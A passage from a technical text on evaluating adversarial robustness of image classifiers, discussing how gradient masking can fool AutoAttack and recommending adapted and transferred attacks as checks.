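AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, which makes results comparable but means the attacks aren't adapted to each one. Three of the four attacks use the network's gradients, so a single operation with misleading gradients can weaken all three. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but it was by far the weakest of the four on the ResNet-50 that Croce and Hein tested, so it may miss many of the adversarial examples that masking hides from the other three.

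No number of failed attacks can prove that a defence is secure. Athalye and colleagues point out that its designer has to show that no attack can succeed, while one successful attack is enough to refute it.

How much more testing a gain needs depends on what the designer changed. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, moving blocks between stages or changing a stem's filters adds no randomness and no new jumps or flat regions like those in MeanSparse. For such changes, AutoAttack and the step and budget checks are reasonable evidence that the gain is not gradient masking. A component that selects, rounds or adds noise also needs to be tested with an attack written for it.

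In either case, a designer can test each network on perturbations computed on the other. This takes little extra computation, since a normal comparison already produces both sets of perturbations. An image should then count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both the direct and the transferred attacks.
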